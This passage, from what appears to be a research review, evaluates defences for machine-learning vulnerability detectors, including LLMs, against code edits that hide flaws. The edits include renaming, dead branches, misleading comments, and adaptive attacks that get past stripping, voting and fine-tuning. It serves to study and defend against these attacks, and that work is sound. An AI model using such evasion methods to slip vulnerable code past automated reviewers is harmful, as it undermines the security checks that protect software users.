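3. Apply that edit to every training function as well, train a new detector on the result, and score it on the edited test functions.
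4. Score the new detector on test functions that carry each of the other edits in turn.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 for every edit on the list and averaged the results. With 11 edits, step 4 produces 110 scores for each detector and dataset, one for every pairing of a training edit with a different test edit.

Ten of the edits were:

- two renamings, of the parameters and of the function
- two rearrangements, which reorder the parameters or move the body into a separate function
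- one deletion, of all comments
- five insertions: code that never runs, a comment, white space, a call to a newly defined function, and code from the training set placed inside a comment

The eleventh gave each function one of these ten at random. The detectors were six small transformers: UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBart. Risse and Böhme measured accuracy on the Devign functions in CodeXGLUE, which are nearly balanced between vulnerable and non-vulnerable, and F1 on VulDeePecker, where 28.7% of examples are vulnerable.

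The table gives the average fall below the undefended detector's clean score, and the restored share that follows from it.

| Dataset and score | Fall with no defence | Fall after training on the same edit | Restored share | Fall after training on a different edit | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE, accuracy | 0.025 | 0.007 | 72% | 0.032 | −28% |
| VulDeePecker, F1 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 81% | 0.059 | −37% |

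The VulDeePecker shares are slightly uncertain because the paper gives the six detectors' average fall without a defence as 0.043, but their individual falls average 0.045. Using 0.045 would make the last share −32%.

Training on the tested edit recovered most of the lost performance, but training on a different edit recovered none of it. Risse and Böhme report that training on a different edit led to an additional decrease of 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. These percentages are relative increases in the loss, and the extra fall was 0.7 points of accuracy on CodeXGLUE and 1.6 points of F1 on VulDeePecker. Each percentage is an average of six ratios, one per detector, so a detector that lost almost nothing counts as much as one that lost a lot. For example, CoTexT's F1 on VulDeePecker fell by 0.006 without a defence and by 0.020 after training on a different edit, so its loss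 more than tripled with a difference of only 1.4 points.

The evidence that training on the wrong edit does harm is less clear. On CodeXGLUE, all six detectors lost a further 0.5 to 0.8 points. These losses are consistent but small, since 0.7 points is about 19 functions in a test set of about 2,700. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better on VulDeePecker after training on a different edit than with no defence.

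In an appendix, Risse and Böhme compared each retrained detector's accuracy on clean code with its accuracy on code carrying an edit other than the one used in retraining. The drops looked very similar to those of the undefended detectors, so retraining on one edit had left the detectors about as sensitive to the others as before. The extra loss therefore probably reflects slightly lower accuracy on clean code. One possible cause is that the algorithm, as written, replaces the clean functions in the training set with the edited ones, whereas ordinary data augmentation keeps both.

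The averages also mix harmless edits with harmful ones. Adding white space changed less than 1% of predictions from right to wrong, and renaming identifiers or deleting comments changed about 1% or less. Reordering the parameters caused a loss of 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and calling a new function caused a loss of 1.8 to 18.1. Because so many edits did little damage, the defences had little to restore on average. No one searched for the most damaging version of an edit either, and Rahman and colleagues found that random renaming is much weaker than targeted renaming.

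Twenty of the 110 pairings aren't strictly left-out tests, because the detector is trained on the random mixture and tested on one of the kinds of edit in it, or the reverse. This overlap can only make protection look better than it is, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

Risse and Böhme applied a randomly chosen basic edit to each CodeXGLUE training function, leaving one edit out of the mixture, and then tested on that edit. For all six detectors, this recovered part of the lost accuracy, more than training on a single different edit but less than training on the tested edit itself. They had expected this because their list contains groups of similar edits. For example, if plain comments are left out, the mixture still includes comments that contain code. They conclude that gains apply only to the specific edits used in training, which fits their single-edit results better than this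 one.

### Three edits in training, eight in the test

ZigZag, the defence that trains two disagreeing classifiers, had done far better on left-out edits two years earlier. Li, Tang and colleagues collected 6,803 C programs, containing 6,865 vulnerable and 10,843 safe functions, from SARD and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of reported flaws. They ran every program through Tigress, a tool that rewrites C code, to produce variants with eight kinds of edit. They chose 80% of the programs at random for training and tested on the rest.

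They hardened four detectors, none of them a transformer. One is a recurrent network that reads program slices, and the other three read whole functions. They trained each one on the original programs and on variants made with three of the eight edits, then tested it on all eight.

The slice-based detector's F1 was 88.1 on clean code. On the full test set, which includes the unedited programs, it was 35.7 without a defence and 81.7 with ZigZag, a restored share of 88%. The next table gives plain averages separately for the three edits used in training and the five left out.

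| Detector | Clean F1, no defence | F1 on trained edits, before → after | Restored share | F1 on left-out edits, before → after | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, recurrent network | 88.1 | 29.5 → 82.5 | 90% | 28.4 → 79.5 | 86% |
| Functions, convolutional network | 82.1 | 43.8 → 67.7 | 62% | 40.2 → 66.6 | 63% |
| Functions, recurrent network | 88.2 | 46.5 → 75.1 | 69% | 43.6 → 73.3 | 67% |
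| Functions as syntax trees, recurrent network | 88.0 | 47.7 → 76.4 | 71% | 44.1 → 75.3 | 71% |

The slice-based detector scored only 3.0 points lower on left-out edits than on trained ones. For the three function-level detectors, the restored share was almost the same for both groups of edits.

Most of this protection didn't depend on the two classifiers. Plain data augmentation, with the same three edits and a single classifier, raised the slice-based detector's total F1 by 34.1 points, and ZigZag added a further 11.9. Li, Tang and colleagues don't break the augmentation result down by edit, but we can estimate it roughly because the total is close to the plain average of nine scores, one for the unedited programs and one for each edit. If augmentation had fully restored F1 on the three trained edits and left the clean score at 88.1, the five left-out edits would have to average about 55,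 up from 28.4, to give the total of 69.8. That is a restored share of about 45%, and it would be higher if augmentation had restored F1 on the trained edits less than fully.

The choice of training edits hardly mattered either. Li, Tang and colleagues also trained the slice-based detector on other sets of three, four and six edits, and on all eight. Detectors trained on the smaller sets scored within 0.7 F1 points of the one trained on all eight, on average.

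The gap was wider on real software. The researchers took flaws reported between 2017 and 2019 in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL, and edited the code that contained them. All the training flaws from real software had been reported before 2017. Before hardening, the slice-based detector had missed 73 edited copies of 19 flaws. By a count from the paper's lists, the hardened detector caught 17 of the 20 copies with kinds of edit used in training (missing 15%) and 37 of the 53 with kinds left out (missing 30%). With so few copies, chance could explain the difference, though it goes in the expected direction. For 12 of the 19 flaws, at least one edit could still hide the flaw from the hardened detector.

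### Why the two studies disagree

On kinds of edit left out of training, Risse and Böhme's detectors recovered none of their lost performance, while ZigZag's recovered between 63% and 86%. ZigZag's training method can't fully explain this difference, since plain augmentation accounts for much of its recovery. The explanations below are inferences that neither study tested.

The most likely explanation is that Tigress leaves similar marks on everything it rewrites. Li, Tang and colleagues print one vulnerable function before and after an edit that splits it in two. Tigress also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, array accesses into pointer expressions and a named constant into a number. Splitting a function doesn't require a different kind of loop. If Tigress makes such changes whichever edit the user selects, all eight groups of test programs share a style that an ordinary detector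 has never seen. That style could cause much of the loss. Training on variants with any three edits would then teach the detector to ignore it, which would explain why the choice of training edits hardly mattered.

Two independent findings give the idea some support. Zhu and colleagues observe that synthetic edits often leave recognisable patterns, and Jung and colleagues' classifier could usually tell code rewritten by GPT-4o-mini from clean code. Risse and Böhme's edits are much smaller. Renaming the parameters leaves the rest of the function unchanged, so a detector trained on renamed parameters learns little that would help against an inserted comment.

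ZigZag's left-out edits also resembled edits used in training. The example above comes from a left-out edit that splits functions, and one of the three training edits splits functions and then splits the calls to the new parts.

ZigZag also trained on several edits at once, which probably helped. Its training set kept the original functions and grew from 10,609 functions to 67,175. Risse and Böhme's main test used one edit at a time and, as the paper describes it, no originals. Their experiment with a mixture of edits recovered part of the lost performance on left-out edits, which brings their results closer to ZigZag's.

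The size of the loss and the quality of the data may matter too. Tigress's edits lowered the slice-based detector's F1 by about 59 points on average, while Risse and Böhme's lowered accuracy on CodeXGLUE by about 2.5 points. A detector can recover from a large loss with a single cause by learning one general rule, such as ignoring an odd style, but no single rule can fix a small loss made up of many unrelated mistakes. Risse and Böhme also checked 100 Devign functions labelled vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and couldn't decide on the other 9. Detectors trained on such labels probably depend on weak cues, which different edits disturb in different ways.

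A single experiment could decide between these explanations, if it used one detector and one dataset throughout. The researchers would first pass the code through Tigress without asking for any edit, merely letting it read the program and print it again. If that alone caused most of the loss, the shared style would be to blame. They would then write each kind of edit in a second, independent tool and test the hardened detector in four ways:

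| | Edits made by the training tool | Edits made by the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind used in training** | The usual same-attack test | Shows whether the defence depends on the tool |
| **Left-out kind** | ZigZag's test | Shows what a defender can expect against a stranger |

If shared traces explain ZigZag's result, its protection should shrink in the right-hand column, even for kinds of edit it trained on. If the number of kinds of edit in training matters more, the restored share should rise in both columns as training goes from one kind to three to nine. The number of training functions would have to stay fixed, so that the effect of more kinds of edit isn't confused with the effect of more training data.

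The main obstacle to these tests is finding a reliable second set of edits. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) lists 94 published kinds of edit, but its researchers re-implemented and confirmed only 16 as behaviour-preserving.

### The theory of training against several kinds of edit

If one edit in training doesn't protect against another, the obvious remedy is to train on all of them. The adversarial-training objective allows this, because its inner maximum can range over every edit on a longer list. But the task also becomes harder. Suppose that renaming can fool a detector on 20% of functions and dead code can fool it on 25%. An attacker who may choose either one succeeds on at least 25% and at most 45%, depending on how far the two groups of functions overlap:

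```
max(r1, r2)  ≤  r(either edit)  ≤  r1 + r2
```

r1 and r2 are the shares of functions that each edit can flip alone. An attacker who applies both edits to the same function may exceed the upper limit, because two edits that fail separately can succeed together. Zhu and colleagues found that combining individually weak edits can make them effective against agents.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical model, robustness to one type of perturbation must come partly at the expense of robustness to another. Their perturbations are small changes to numerical inputs such as images, but the same conflict could arise in code. Suppose a detector has one strong cue, the name of a function that often appears near flaws, and many weak cues spread over the rest of the text. Renaming can remove the strong cue,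 so a detector that resists renaming must rely on the weak ones. Inserted text can swamp those weak cues, so no weighting of the cues resists both edits.

A detector that based its predictions on what the code does would avoid this conflict. For code, the trade-off is therefore a risk for detectors that rely on surface cues, and the results so far suggest that most do.

Tramèr and Boneh also found the trade-off in experiments. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained against three types of perturbation together reached only 50% accuracy under attack. Models trained against a single type did better on that type. Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking, in which training makes the model's gradients misleading. The search for hard examples then finds only easy ones, so the model seems more robust than it is. Attacks that blended two types of perturbation lowered the accuracy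 further.

Other image studies differ on how far protection carries over. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic distortion, which warps an image, carried over poorly to other perturbations and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them. The paper recommends testing several types of perturbation at several strengths. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that training on natural changes, such as distorting an image or covering part of it, usually helped against other natural changes that the model hadn't trained on, and helped more than adversarial training did. However, training on elastic distortion failed to protect against random noise on three of the datasets.

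ZigZag shows no sign of a trade-off, since training on all eight edits worked slightly better than training on fewer. But if the eight edits share a style, they are closer to one type of perturbation than to eight, and the theory barely applies to them.

### Repetitions since 2025

The closest recent repetition is *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), which tests the small models CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Its new attack inserts dead code, rewrites control structures, reorders statements and then renames variables and functions. The researchers ran this attack and two earlier ones on half of the test functions and fine-tuned each detector on the results of one attack at a time. Their fixed test sets were the edited functions from the other half that had fooled the detectors.

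The table gives accuracy on the functions edited by the new attack, according to the attack that supplied the training examples.

| Training examples from | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same attack | 64.9% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| An earlier attack on structure and names | 58.1% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| An earlier attack on names only | 47.4% | 58.5% | 46.6% | 50.8% |

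Training on renaming alone left CodeBERT and CodeT5 slightly below chance on functions attacked with a different kind of edit. These functions were split almost evenly between vulnerable and safe ones, so random guessing would score about 50%. The undefended detectors score 0% on them because the researchers kept only successful attacks, so a score of 50.8% does not show that training restored about half of the lost accuracy.

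This is a poor result, because renaming accounts for much of the new attack's success. Without renaming, the attack's average success rate against CodeBERT across the paper's three tasks fell from 77% to 29%. Detectors trained on renamed code still did poorly when renaming was combined with structural changes, although the earlier attack may also have chosen different kinds of names.

It is unclear which dataset the paper used. The paper names the Juliet suite, a synthetic collection, but its split of 21,854, 2,732 and 2,732 functions matches Devign's, and its clean accuracy of about 64% is also typical of Devign. The researchers attacked two newer models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, but retrained only the three older ones.

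Two earlier papers used similar cross-attack tests. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), training on examples from the paper's own attack usually gave the best protection, even against two other attacks. In five cases another attack's examples worked better, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between training and test examples from the same attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports similar gains for vulnerability prediction whichever attack supplied the training examples. This seems to contradict Risse and Böhme, but the test again used a stored set of adversarial examples. Any retraining moves the detector's decision boundary a little, and that alone can correct its answers on some examples that an attack had only just pushed across the boundary.

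Studies of larger language models cover parts of the design. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on all five of their kinds of edit, so they tested no kind left out of training, and the gains were still uneven across the five. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on clean code only, so all seven edits in the test, two renamings and five insertions, were new to the models. F1 fell by 3.86 to 7.21 points.

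The same researchers also trained versions of the models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These versions mostly lost no more than 1.12 points under edits left out of training, but their clean scores were much lower than those of the ordinary versions. When the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, Qwen3-8B had a clean F1 of 83.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 67.4 with reasoning. Even if the ordinary version had lost the full 7.21 points, it would still have scored above 76, so the restored share of the reasoning version is negative.

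Results on left-out edits also depend heavily on which edits the researchers pick. In Risse and Böhme's test, UniXcoder lost 4.3 points of accuracy on CodeXGLUE, more than any other detector. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, it lost only 0.1% on average under four edits to conditions and loops. The researchers credit UniXcoder's pre-training, which includes a contrastive task that teaches it to treat altered versions of an input alike. If they are right, that protection didn't extend to comments, because a simple inserted comment hurt UniXcoder much more than the other five detectors in Risse and Böhme's test.

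Lekssays and colleagues tested their slice-reading detector with one edit from each of Risse and Böhme's four categories (renaming, reordering, insertion and removal). The damage again varied widely between edits and datasets.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* leaves programming languages out of training instead of kinds of edit. It pre-trains encoders on edited Java and Python programs and tests them on C and C++ as well. Robustness improved on every edited test set, by a median of 8.1 points for finding duplicate code and 3.6 for classifying programs. The tests used the same six kinds of edit as the pre-training, and the researchers claim robustness only to those kinds.

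*Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of ordinary text, comes closer to the test that code still lacks. It trained language-model representations to ignore six families of paraphrase and to react to changes of meaning, leaving out two other families each time. Protection carried over fully to questions and passive sentences, and moderately well to casual and technical rewrites. For simplified and wordy versions, the representations kept only 60% to 69% of their selectivity, which is how much more strongly they react to meaning than to wording. An average over all left-out families would have hidden this difference, just as Risse and Böhme's average over 11 edits hides the difference between added white space and a call to a new function.

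## Tests in which the attack is run again on the defended detector

An attacker can search for new edits that fool a hardened detector instead of reusing the ones that fooled the old one. Suppose 100 of a function's 1,000 possible renamings fool the original detector, and after retraining, the 100 that work are a new random draw from the same 1,000. A stored renaming that fooled the original detector then has a one in ten chance of fooling the retrained one. A test with stored examples would therefore show the attack success rate falling from 100% to 10%, even though an attacker who tries all 1,000 renamings would still succeed every time.

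### Adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the agreed limits on what they may change. The paper recommends running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if it withstands all of them. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them always succeeds.

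Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning conferences, although nearly all had come with an adaptive test. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

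Two of their recommendations matter for code. The attack should cover the whole defence, including any step that processes the input before it reaches the model, so a test of a purifier has to search for edits that survive purification. Adversarial training should also use a strong attack to generate its examples, because a model trained with an attack that often fails to find its mistakes won't resist a better one.

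*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Fine-tuning against five kinds of edit

Sun and colleagues ran the most informative test of this kind on a vulnerability detector. They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and a similar dataset called DiverseVul, and removed duplicates across the three. Their attacks use five variants of edit:

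- renaming a variable
- adding a comment
- defining a macro (a named shorthand that the compiler expands) that the function doesn't use
- adding a block that a preprocessor directive switches off before compilation
- adding a branch that never runs

For each variant, they searched for one piece of text that worked on ten sample functions and then used it on all the others. An attacker who searched separately for each function could probably do better.

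Their main measure is complete resistance, the share of the vulnerabilities found on clean code that the detector still finds under each of the five variants. It equals 100% minus the success rate of an attacker who can choose whichever variant works. It can't be calculated from the success rates of the individual variants alone. For example, when each variant hides 20% of the vulnerabilities, complete resistance is 80% if all five hide the same ones and 0% if no two hide the same one. Adding a sixth variant can lower complete resistance but not raise it.

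Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on clean vulnerable functions, attacked copies of them, and 500 safe functions. They then searched for new attack text on the hardened model, starting from a different random seed, and tested that text on functions left out of training. The table adds the share of recall restored for each edit, calculated from their success rates and clean recall.

| Kind of edit | Attack success before | Attack success after | Restored share |
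|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled preprocessor block | 99.03% | 0.00% | 79% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% | 51% |
| Unused macro | 65.46% | 16.91% | 48% |
| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% | 14% |
| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% | −111% |
| Whichever works | 99.87% | 96.12% | 3% |

The restored shares are lower than expected from the success rates because fine-tuning also reduced clean recall, from 31.04% to 24.72%. The share for renaming is below −100% because the hardened model found 2.6% of all the flaws under that attack, while the original found 17.5%.

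Complete resistance rose about thirtyfold, from 0.13% to 3.88%, but remained very low. Before fine-tuning, the model found 1,552 of the 5,000 flaws on clean code, and about 2 of those (0.13%) were still found under all five variants. After fine-tuning, it would find 1,236 of the 5,000 (24.72%) on clean code, and about 48 of those (3.88%) under all five variants. The figure of 48 is scaled up, because Sun and colleagues tested the hardened model only on the held-out part of the 5,000. An attacker with all five variants available could therefore leave about 4,952 flaws undetected by the hardened detector, compared with 4,998 by the original.

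The defence worked best on text that the compiler discards. A model can learn to ignore all comments and preprocessor lines, and this simple rule also covers attack text it has not seen before. No such rule exists for names, because a renamed variable appears throughout the code that the model has to read. A dead branch looks like live code unless the model can determine that its condition is false. This explanation is an inference. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifted the model's decision boundary and made it more sensitive to names.

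Even the near-zero figure for comments calls for some caution, because the search for comments was weak even on the original Llama. Comments that Sun and colleagues found on a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters, hid 64.50% of the flaws from the original Llama, while those found on Llama itself hid only 42.01%. For macros, the figures were 96.33% and 65.46%. Putting the comment in a different place also raised its success on the original Llama, to 74.94%. Sun and colleagues report neither attacks borrowed from another model nor other comment positions for the hardened model. Some of the fall to 0.16% may therefore come from a failed search, the problem that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

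### Stripping and voting

Stripping comments and preprocessor directives before the detector reads the code reduced the success of three attack variants to zero. No new search is needed to confirm this, because deleted text can't influence the model. Stripping did not undo renaming or remove dead branches.

An adaptive attacker would switch to a change that stripping does not remove, such as adding dead branches. Dead branches alone hid 86.66% of the flaws that the original Llama had found, and 97.51% of those found by CodeAstra, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developer fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. These rates are lower limits on the attacker's success after stripping, and renaming as well could only raise them. Stripping also changes which flaws the detector finds in clean code.

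Voting did less. Sun and colleagues made five copies of each function, randomly renamed up to two variables in each, and took the majority verdict. Against renaming, the attack success rate fell as follows:

| Model | One reading | Majority of five | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 43.49% | 34.57% | 8.9 |
| CodeAstra, 7 billion | 85.41% | 82.71% | 2.7 |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 16.27% | 14.63% | 1.6 |

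These attacks were apparently found on the undefended models. A competent search that took the vote into account would do at least as well, so the gains are probably the most this defence can offer.

A small calculation shows why they are so modest. Suppose a function has seven names, one of them chosen by the attacker to mislead the detector, and the defence replaces two names at random in each copy. Each copy then loses the misleading name with probability 2/7. At least three of the five copies lose it only about 14% of the time, so in most votes the majority of copies still contain the attack.

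Han and colleagues' voting defence did much better, and it disturbs far more of the code, so almost every copy changes the misleading name. The defence relies on small changes undoing a successful edit, which is plausible for an edit that barely fooled one small model on one function, but less plausible for a name that Sun and colleagues selected because it worked on many functions at once.

### Limits of the experiment

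The fine-tuning result comes from one weak model, which found less than a third of the flaws in clean code. The model was also trained with the one-round shortcut, and repeating the attack throughout training might have closed the gap on renaming. Nobody has tested that approach on a language model of this size with the same five variants.

Sun and colleagues checked the effect of chance only for renaming, by repeating the search on the undefended models with three different sets of sample functions. The attack success rate against Llama averaged 31.1% with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the 43.49% in the main results is somewhat high. That spread is much too small to explain the rise to 89.56%, but the higher figure comes from a single search on the hardened model, and each of the other figures in the right-hand half of the comparison also comes from a single search.

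Sun and colleagues also didn't run any of the edited functions. The datasets contain functions without the programs around them, so they checked the edits with a parser and compiled a subset of 1,434. Every function with an added comment, macro, disabled block or dead branch still compiled. For these edits the missing runtime check matters little, because the added text never runs. Renaming is riskier, because the new name can clash with an existing one and stop the function compiling. Sun and colleagues counted those cases as failed attacks, so these cases don't inflate the success rate.

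The names that the search finds often look odd, and a project's style checker might reject them. This experiment doesn't show whether attackers could find equally effective names that look ordinary.

### Other tests since 2025

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, compare stored and renewed attacks on the same defences. They used only comments, which another language model wrote and then revised for up to five rounds in response to the detector's explanations. The test covered 125 newly written C and C++ functions with null-pointer flaws, which compiled and passed whatever tests their projects had. The four detectors were:

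- OpenVul, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters
- VulnLLM-R, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion
- Vul-RAG, which gives GPT-4o-mini similar known flaws to compare with the code
- VulTrial, in which several copies of GPT-4o debate whether the code is vulnerable

One defence has the detector analyse the code with the comments removed in a separate call, then gives it that analysis along with the full code. The table shows the attack success rate first for the comments written for the undefended detector, then for the full attack with revisions.

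| Detector | Initial comments, no defence | Same comments, defended | Full attack, no defence | Full attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 81.7% | 18.3% | 97.4% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 62.8% | 0.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 43.2% | 35.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 96.2% |

For VulTrial, the defence stops four in ten attacks that use the stored comments, but fewer than one in twenty that use revised comments. OpenVul shows a similar but smaller drop. For Vul-RAG, the stored comments make the defence look weaker than it is. Reusing old examples therefore usually overstates how well a defence works, but it can also hide a real benefit. VulnLLM-R continued to detect every flaw through all five rounds, the best adaptive result for any detector here, though it was tested only against comments.

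The results varied because the detectors use the separate analysis differently. VulTrial's later agents can argue against it and overturn it, and Vul-RAG looks up new examples that can outweigh it. Simply instructing a detector to distrust comments helped much less, and the full attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of the four detectors.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru got their lowest attack success rates, under 3%, with a filter that uses a separate model to delete comments that the visible code can't confirm. They tested it only on comments from earlier attacks and didn't let the attacker write new ones to get past it. Those rates are therefore not comparable with the right-hand column of the table, and the filter's real strength is unknown.

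*NatGVD* (2025) tests structural edits, such as negating conditions, splitting assignments and converting loops, against detectors that read code as graphs. The researchers hardened one of these detectors, ReGVD, by adding edited copies to its training set, almost doubling its size. They then applied the same kinds of edit to 40 functions left out of training. The edits hid 19 of these functions (47.5%) from the original detector and 3 (7.5%) from the hardened one. If the hardened detector still found all 40 in their unedited form, the added training recovered 84% of the lost detections.

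That is far better than Llama's result against Sun and colleagues' attack, but the test was easier. The attack works through a fixed list of edits without feedback from the detector, so running it again is a weaker test than a new search, and the training used the same list. The researchers also tried several amounts of added data and chose the one that gave the lowest attack success rate on those 40 functions, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones. With only 40 functions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

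The same paper tests a majority vote among three graph detectors on 13,870 edited functions, each of which had fooled at least one of them. The vote got 16.88% wrong. These were again stored examples, and a function that fools only one of the three detectors can't make the majority wrong. An attacker who set out to fool two detectors at once would face a harder search, but the test doesn't show how much harder.

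Reusing attack examples is still common. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, from September 2026, acknowledges that its fixed test sets don't measure robustness over the whole test set. *Peer Pressure* uses an attacker that adapts, but only in training. In the final test, the frozen detector scores 5.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on four applications it hasn't seen. The attacker also writes new flaws into code and hides them, so the gain doesn't measure resistance to edits that preserve the code's behaviour.

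### Do newer models need less defence?

Sun and colleagues attacked six undefended models. They searched for attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and transferred them unchanged to all six. For three models whose weights they could use, they also fitted attacks to each model directly. The last column applies the lowest complete resistance to the number of flaws each model found on clean code.

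| Model | Recall on clean code | False alarms on 500 safe functions | Complete resistance, transferred attacks | Complete resistance, fitted attacks | Flaws found under every edit, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% | 2 |
| CodeAstra, 7 billion | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% | 4 |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 99.0% | – | 12.28% | 9.61% | 476 |
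| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.62% | – | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.00% | – | 299 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 55.96% | – | 2,060 |

GPT-5-mini, the newest of the six, stood out by still detecting more than half of the flaws it had found before the attack, and no single kind of edit hid more than 28.14% of them. But it also raised an alarm on 54.4% of safe functions. Some of its resistance probably comes from a tendency to call functions vulnerable, since a detector that flagged every function would have perfect complete resistance but be useless. The same may be true of StarCoder2, which had 99% recall, but Sun and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it. CodeAstra flagged safe functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so it had little real detection ability to protect.

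GPT-5-mini was also tested only with transferred attacks, because its weights aren't public. Such tests can badly understate how vulnerable a detector is. Transferred renamings hid 4.72% of flaws from CodeAstra, while renamings fitted to it hid 85.41%. For Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 26.94% and 92.60%. When Sun and colleagues attacked GPT-5-mini with renamings fitted to that larger Qwen model instead of the smaller one, the success rate rose only from 10.62% to 13.4%. This makes it less likely that the smaller model was simply a poor source of attacks, but it doesn't show how well a search run on GPT-5-mini itself would do.

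*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) is more optimistic about newer models. Thornton wrote misleading comments for 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws without comments, and the comments made no statistically significant difference to any of the eight models. More elaborate comments were no better at misleading them. The three open models found only 53% to 72% of the flaws but resisted the comments just as well, so the resistance doesn't seem to depend on a model being new or strong.

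*Trusting the Tool* (2026) contrasts this null result with that of Wu and Nita-Rotaru, whose comments hid more than 90% of the flaws from every detector. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the attacks. Thornton wrote the comments once, without seeing any model's answers, and names adaptive attackers as a case the study leaves out. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried one fixed comment on their own four detectors, it hid only 2.6% to 17.3% of the flaws. Comments tailored to each detector's explanation hid 43% to 100% at the first attempt, and more than 90% on all four detectors after revision. Fixed comments therefore had little effect in either study, and only Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried tailored ones. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) finds that attackers have a similar advantage with the text that accompanies a code change, because they can keep refining it while the reviewer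 has one chance to notice.

The strongest model Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested was GPT-4o, which was already old, and Thornton did not run a tailored attack on any of the commercial models. Neither study shows how well a detector built on a 2026 frontier model would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

The limited evidence on frontier models doesn't suggest that they can do without a defence. The 2026 agents that Zhu and colleagues tested lost a large part of their successes to restructurings not tailored to them. An attacker who searched for the worst restructuring would cause at least as large a loss.

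## What hardening costs, and whether the detector still recognises vulnerabilities

A defence changes how a detector treats ordinary code as well as attacked code, and most of the code a detector reads is ordinary.

### Clean scores after hardening

Li, Tang and colleagues hardened four detectors with ZigZag, the method that trains two disagreeing classifiers. On unedited programs, two of the detectors improved and two got worse:

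| Detector | F1 | Safe examples flagged | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, recurrent network | 88.1 → 92.0 | 7.0% → 2.2% | 9.9% → 10.9% |
| Functions, convolutional network | 82.1 → 83.1 | 10.5% → 9.8% | 18.8% → 17.9% |
| Functions, recurrent network | 88.2 → 85.5 | 7.3% → 7.5% | 12.0% → 16.5% |
| Functions as syntax trees, recurrent network | 88.0 → 86.6 | 7.3% → 7.5% | 12.4% → 14.5% |

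The slice-based detector gained because it raised far fewer false alarms, although it also missed slightly more flaws. The recurrent network that reads whole functions lost the most, missing about one flaw in six instead of one in eight. Average F1 across all four detectors rose by 0.2 points.

Adversarial fine-tuning did more damage to Llama 3.1 8B, reducing its clean recall from 31.04% to 24.72%, a loss of about one-fifth. Sun and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for the hardened model, so it is unclear whether it became worse at distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones or only flags fewer functions overall. The original model flagged 31.0% of vulnerable functions and 16.8% of safe ones, a gap of 14.2 points. The gap would be unchanged if the hardened model flagged 10.5% of safe functions.

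They attribute the loss to an over-correction towards "vulnerable" on code that looks attacked. That alone would not make the model miss more flaws in clean code, but the makeup of the training data could explain both effects. Every attacked copy in the training set was labelled "vulnerable", and all 500 safe functions were clean. A model trained on this mixture can learn that odd inserted text signals a flaw and that ordinary-looking code is probably safe. Inserting the same text into safe functions and counting the false alarms would test this inference.

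Defences that process the input affect clean scores too. Sun and colleagues stripped comments and preprocessor directives from unattacked functions and ran the undefended models again:

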